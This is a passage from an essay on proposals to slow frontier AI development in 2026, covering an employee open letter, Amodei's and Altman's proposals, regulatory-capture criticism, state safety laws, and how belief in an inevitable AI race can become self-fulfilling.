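Many people inside the AI companies now want such an agreement. On July 28, 2026, employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed it by the next day. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They do not yet ask anyone to slow down. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (Mowshowitz) includes the letter's text.

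**Pacing** means controlling when developers may build AI above a certain level of capability. AI Futures Project had earlier proposed starting with an international agreement, but its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation.

In January, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", but he changed his mind and wrote in his September essay that companies must slow down. He still thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the weak models of the time would have revealed little about how to control dangerous ones.

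Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law in November:

- Companies must assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders must test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators must work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- There must be a speed limit on AI that builds better AI.
- The government must be able to pace the most advanced development, including by blocking risky training.

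The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build the next one. If a generation takes four months, a wait of two to three months would cut the number of generations from three a year to about two. It would also set a minimum time per generation, which in Ord's analysis is enough to stop progress from heading towards infinity. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build such AI first and that it can be safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the safety claim more than he argues for it.

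On November 30, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. If they mean it, their position contradicts Sutton's third step. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to cooperate but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

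### Who would benefit?

Critics on the right and left suspect **regulatory capture**, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase to describe Amodei's November plan. In October, he had objected to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his fear that it would eventually include much smaller companies. His fear is reasonable, because a startup can rent a thousand H100 chips, which could do that many calculations in a little under ten months at 40% of their top speed for standard 16-bit training. Congress could fix the problem by raising the threshold as chips get cheaper.

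From the left, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) insists that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. It also notes that Anthropic's chief executive wants to slow the AI race, which Anthropic is winning.

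This affects whether an agreement would last. A company in the lead gains more from joint caution than one that is behind, because the rules help preserve its lead. For a company in third place, the payoff for joint caution might be 1 instead of 3, and it would then have a reason to race even in the second table. But a rule can help Anthropic and still make AI safer, so the risk of regulatory capture is a better argument for having someone else write the rules than for having no rules.

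### What the law requires

On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's ideas have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

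The binding rules come mainly from three states. The Paypers describes two of them in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the third in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Does it limit the pace of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Request | No, it asks for the means to do so |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No |
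| Amodei's five principles | Proposal, which Anthropic partly follows | Yes, if Congress passed them |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Proposal | Yes, if companies agreed |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, it requires safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | No, it requires safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours |
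| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | No, it adds yearly independent audits from 2028 |

None of these laws makes racing expensive. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and its fines are for missing paperwork, not for moving too fast. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest of these developers. The lead lawmakers behind three state laws seem to agree that more is necessary. In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged companies to coordinate the pace of AI development and said this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

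Governments can already stop a model when they want to. On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The interruption was short and the order covered only one company, but it shows that the premise has to rest on the claim that no government will interfere for long enough, since governments are able to interfere.

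### How a forecast can help to make itself true

Someone can believe that AI will replace people and still have good reason to resist. Everyone dies eventually, but doctors are useful because it matters when and how people die. Even if superintelligence is certain to arrive, it matters whether it comes in 2028 or 2048, and whether anyone knows how to control it by then. Braverman similarly urges mathematicians to decide what they want to happen instead of asking what will happen.

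Giving up because of the forecast can also make it more likely to come true. Fisher and Severini write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. The second table shows how this could happen. A company that thinks its rival is 60% likely to be cautious should be cautious too. If it then reads that nobody will ever slow down and lowers its estimate to 40%, it should race, even though the technology and the payoffs are the same. If its rival reads the same article, they both race, as the article predicted. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the belief in inevitable doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", although he also wrote that slowing AI down is untenable.

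The effect can also work in the other direction, because each public call for restraint gives rivals some reason to expect restraint. But a promise of caution is weak evidence, since a company that secretly plans to race would also gain by making one. In the second table, such a company gets 2 if its rival is cautious and 1 if its rival races. Evaluators inside each company could do more than promises to raise a rival's estimate of the chance that the company will be cautious, provided that they are free to report what they see.
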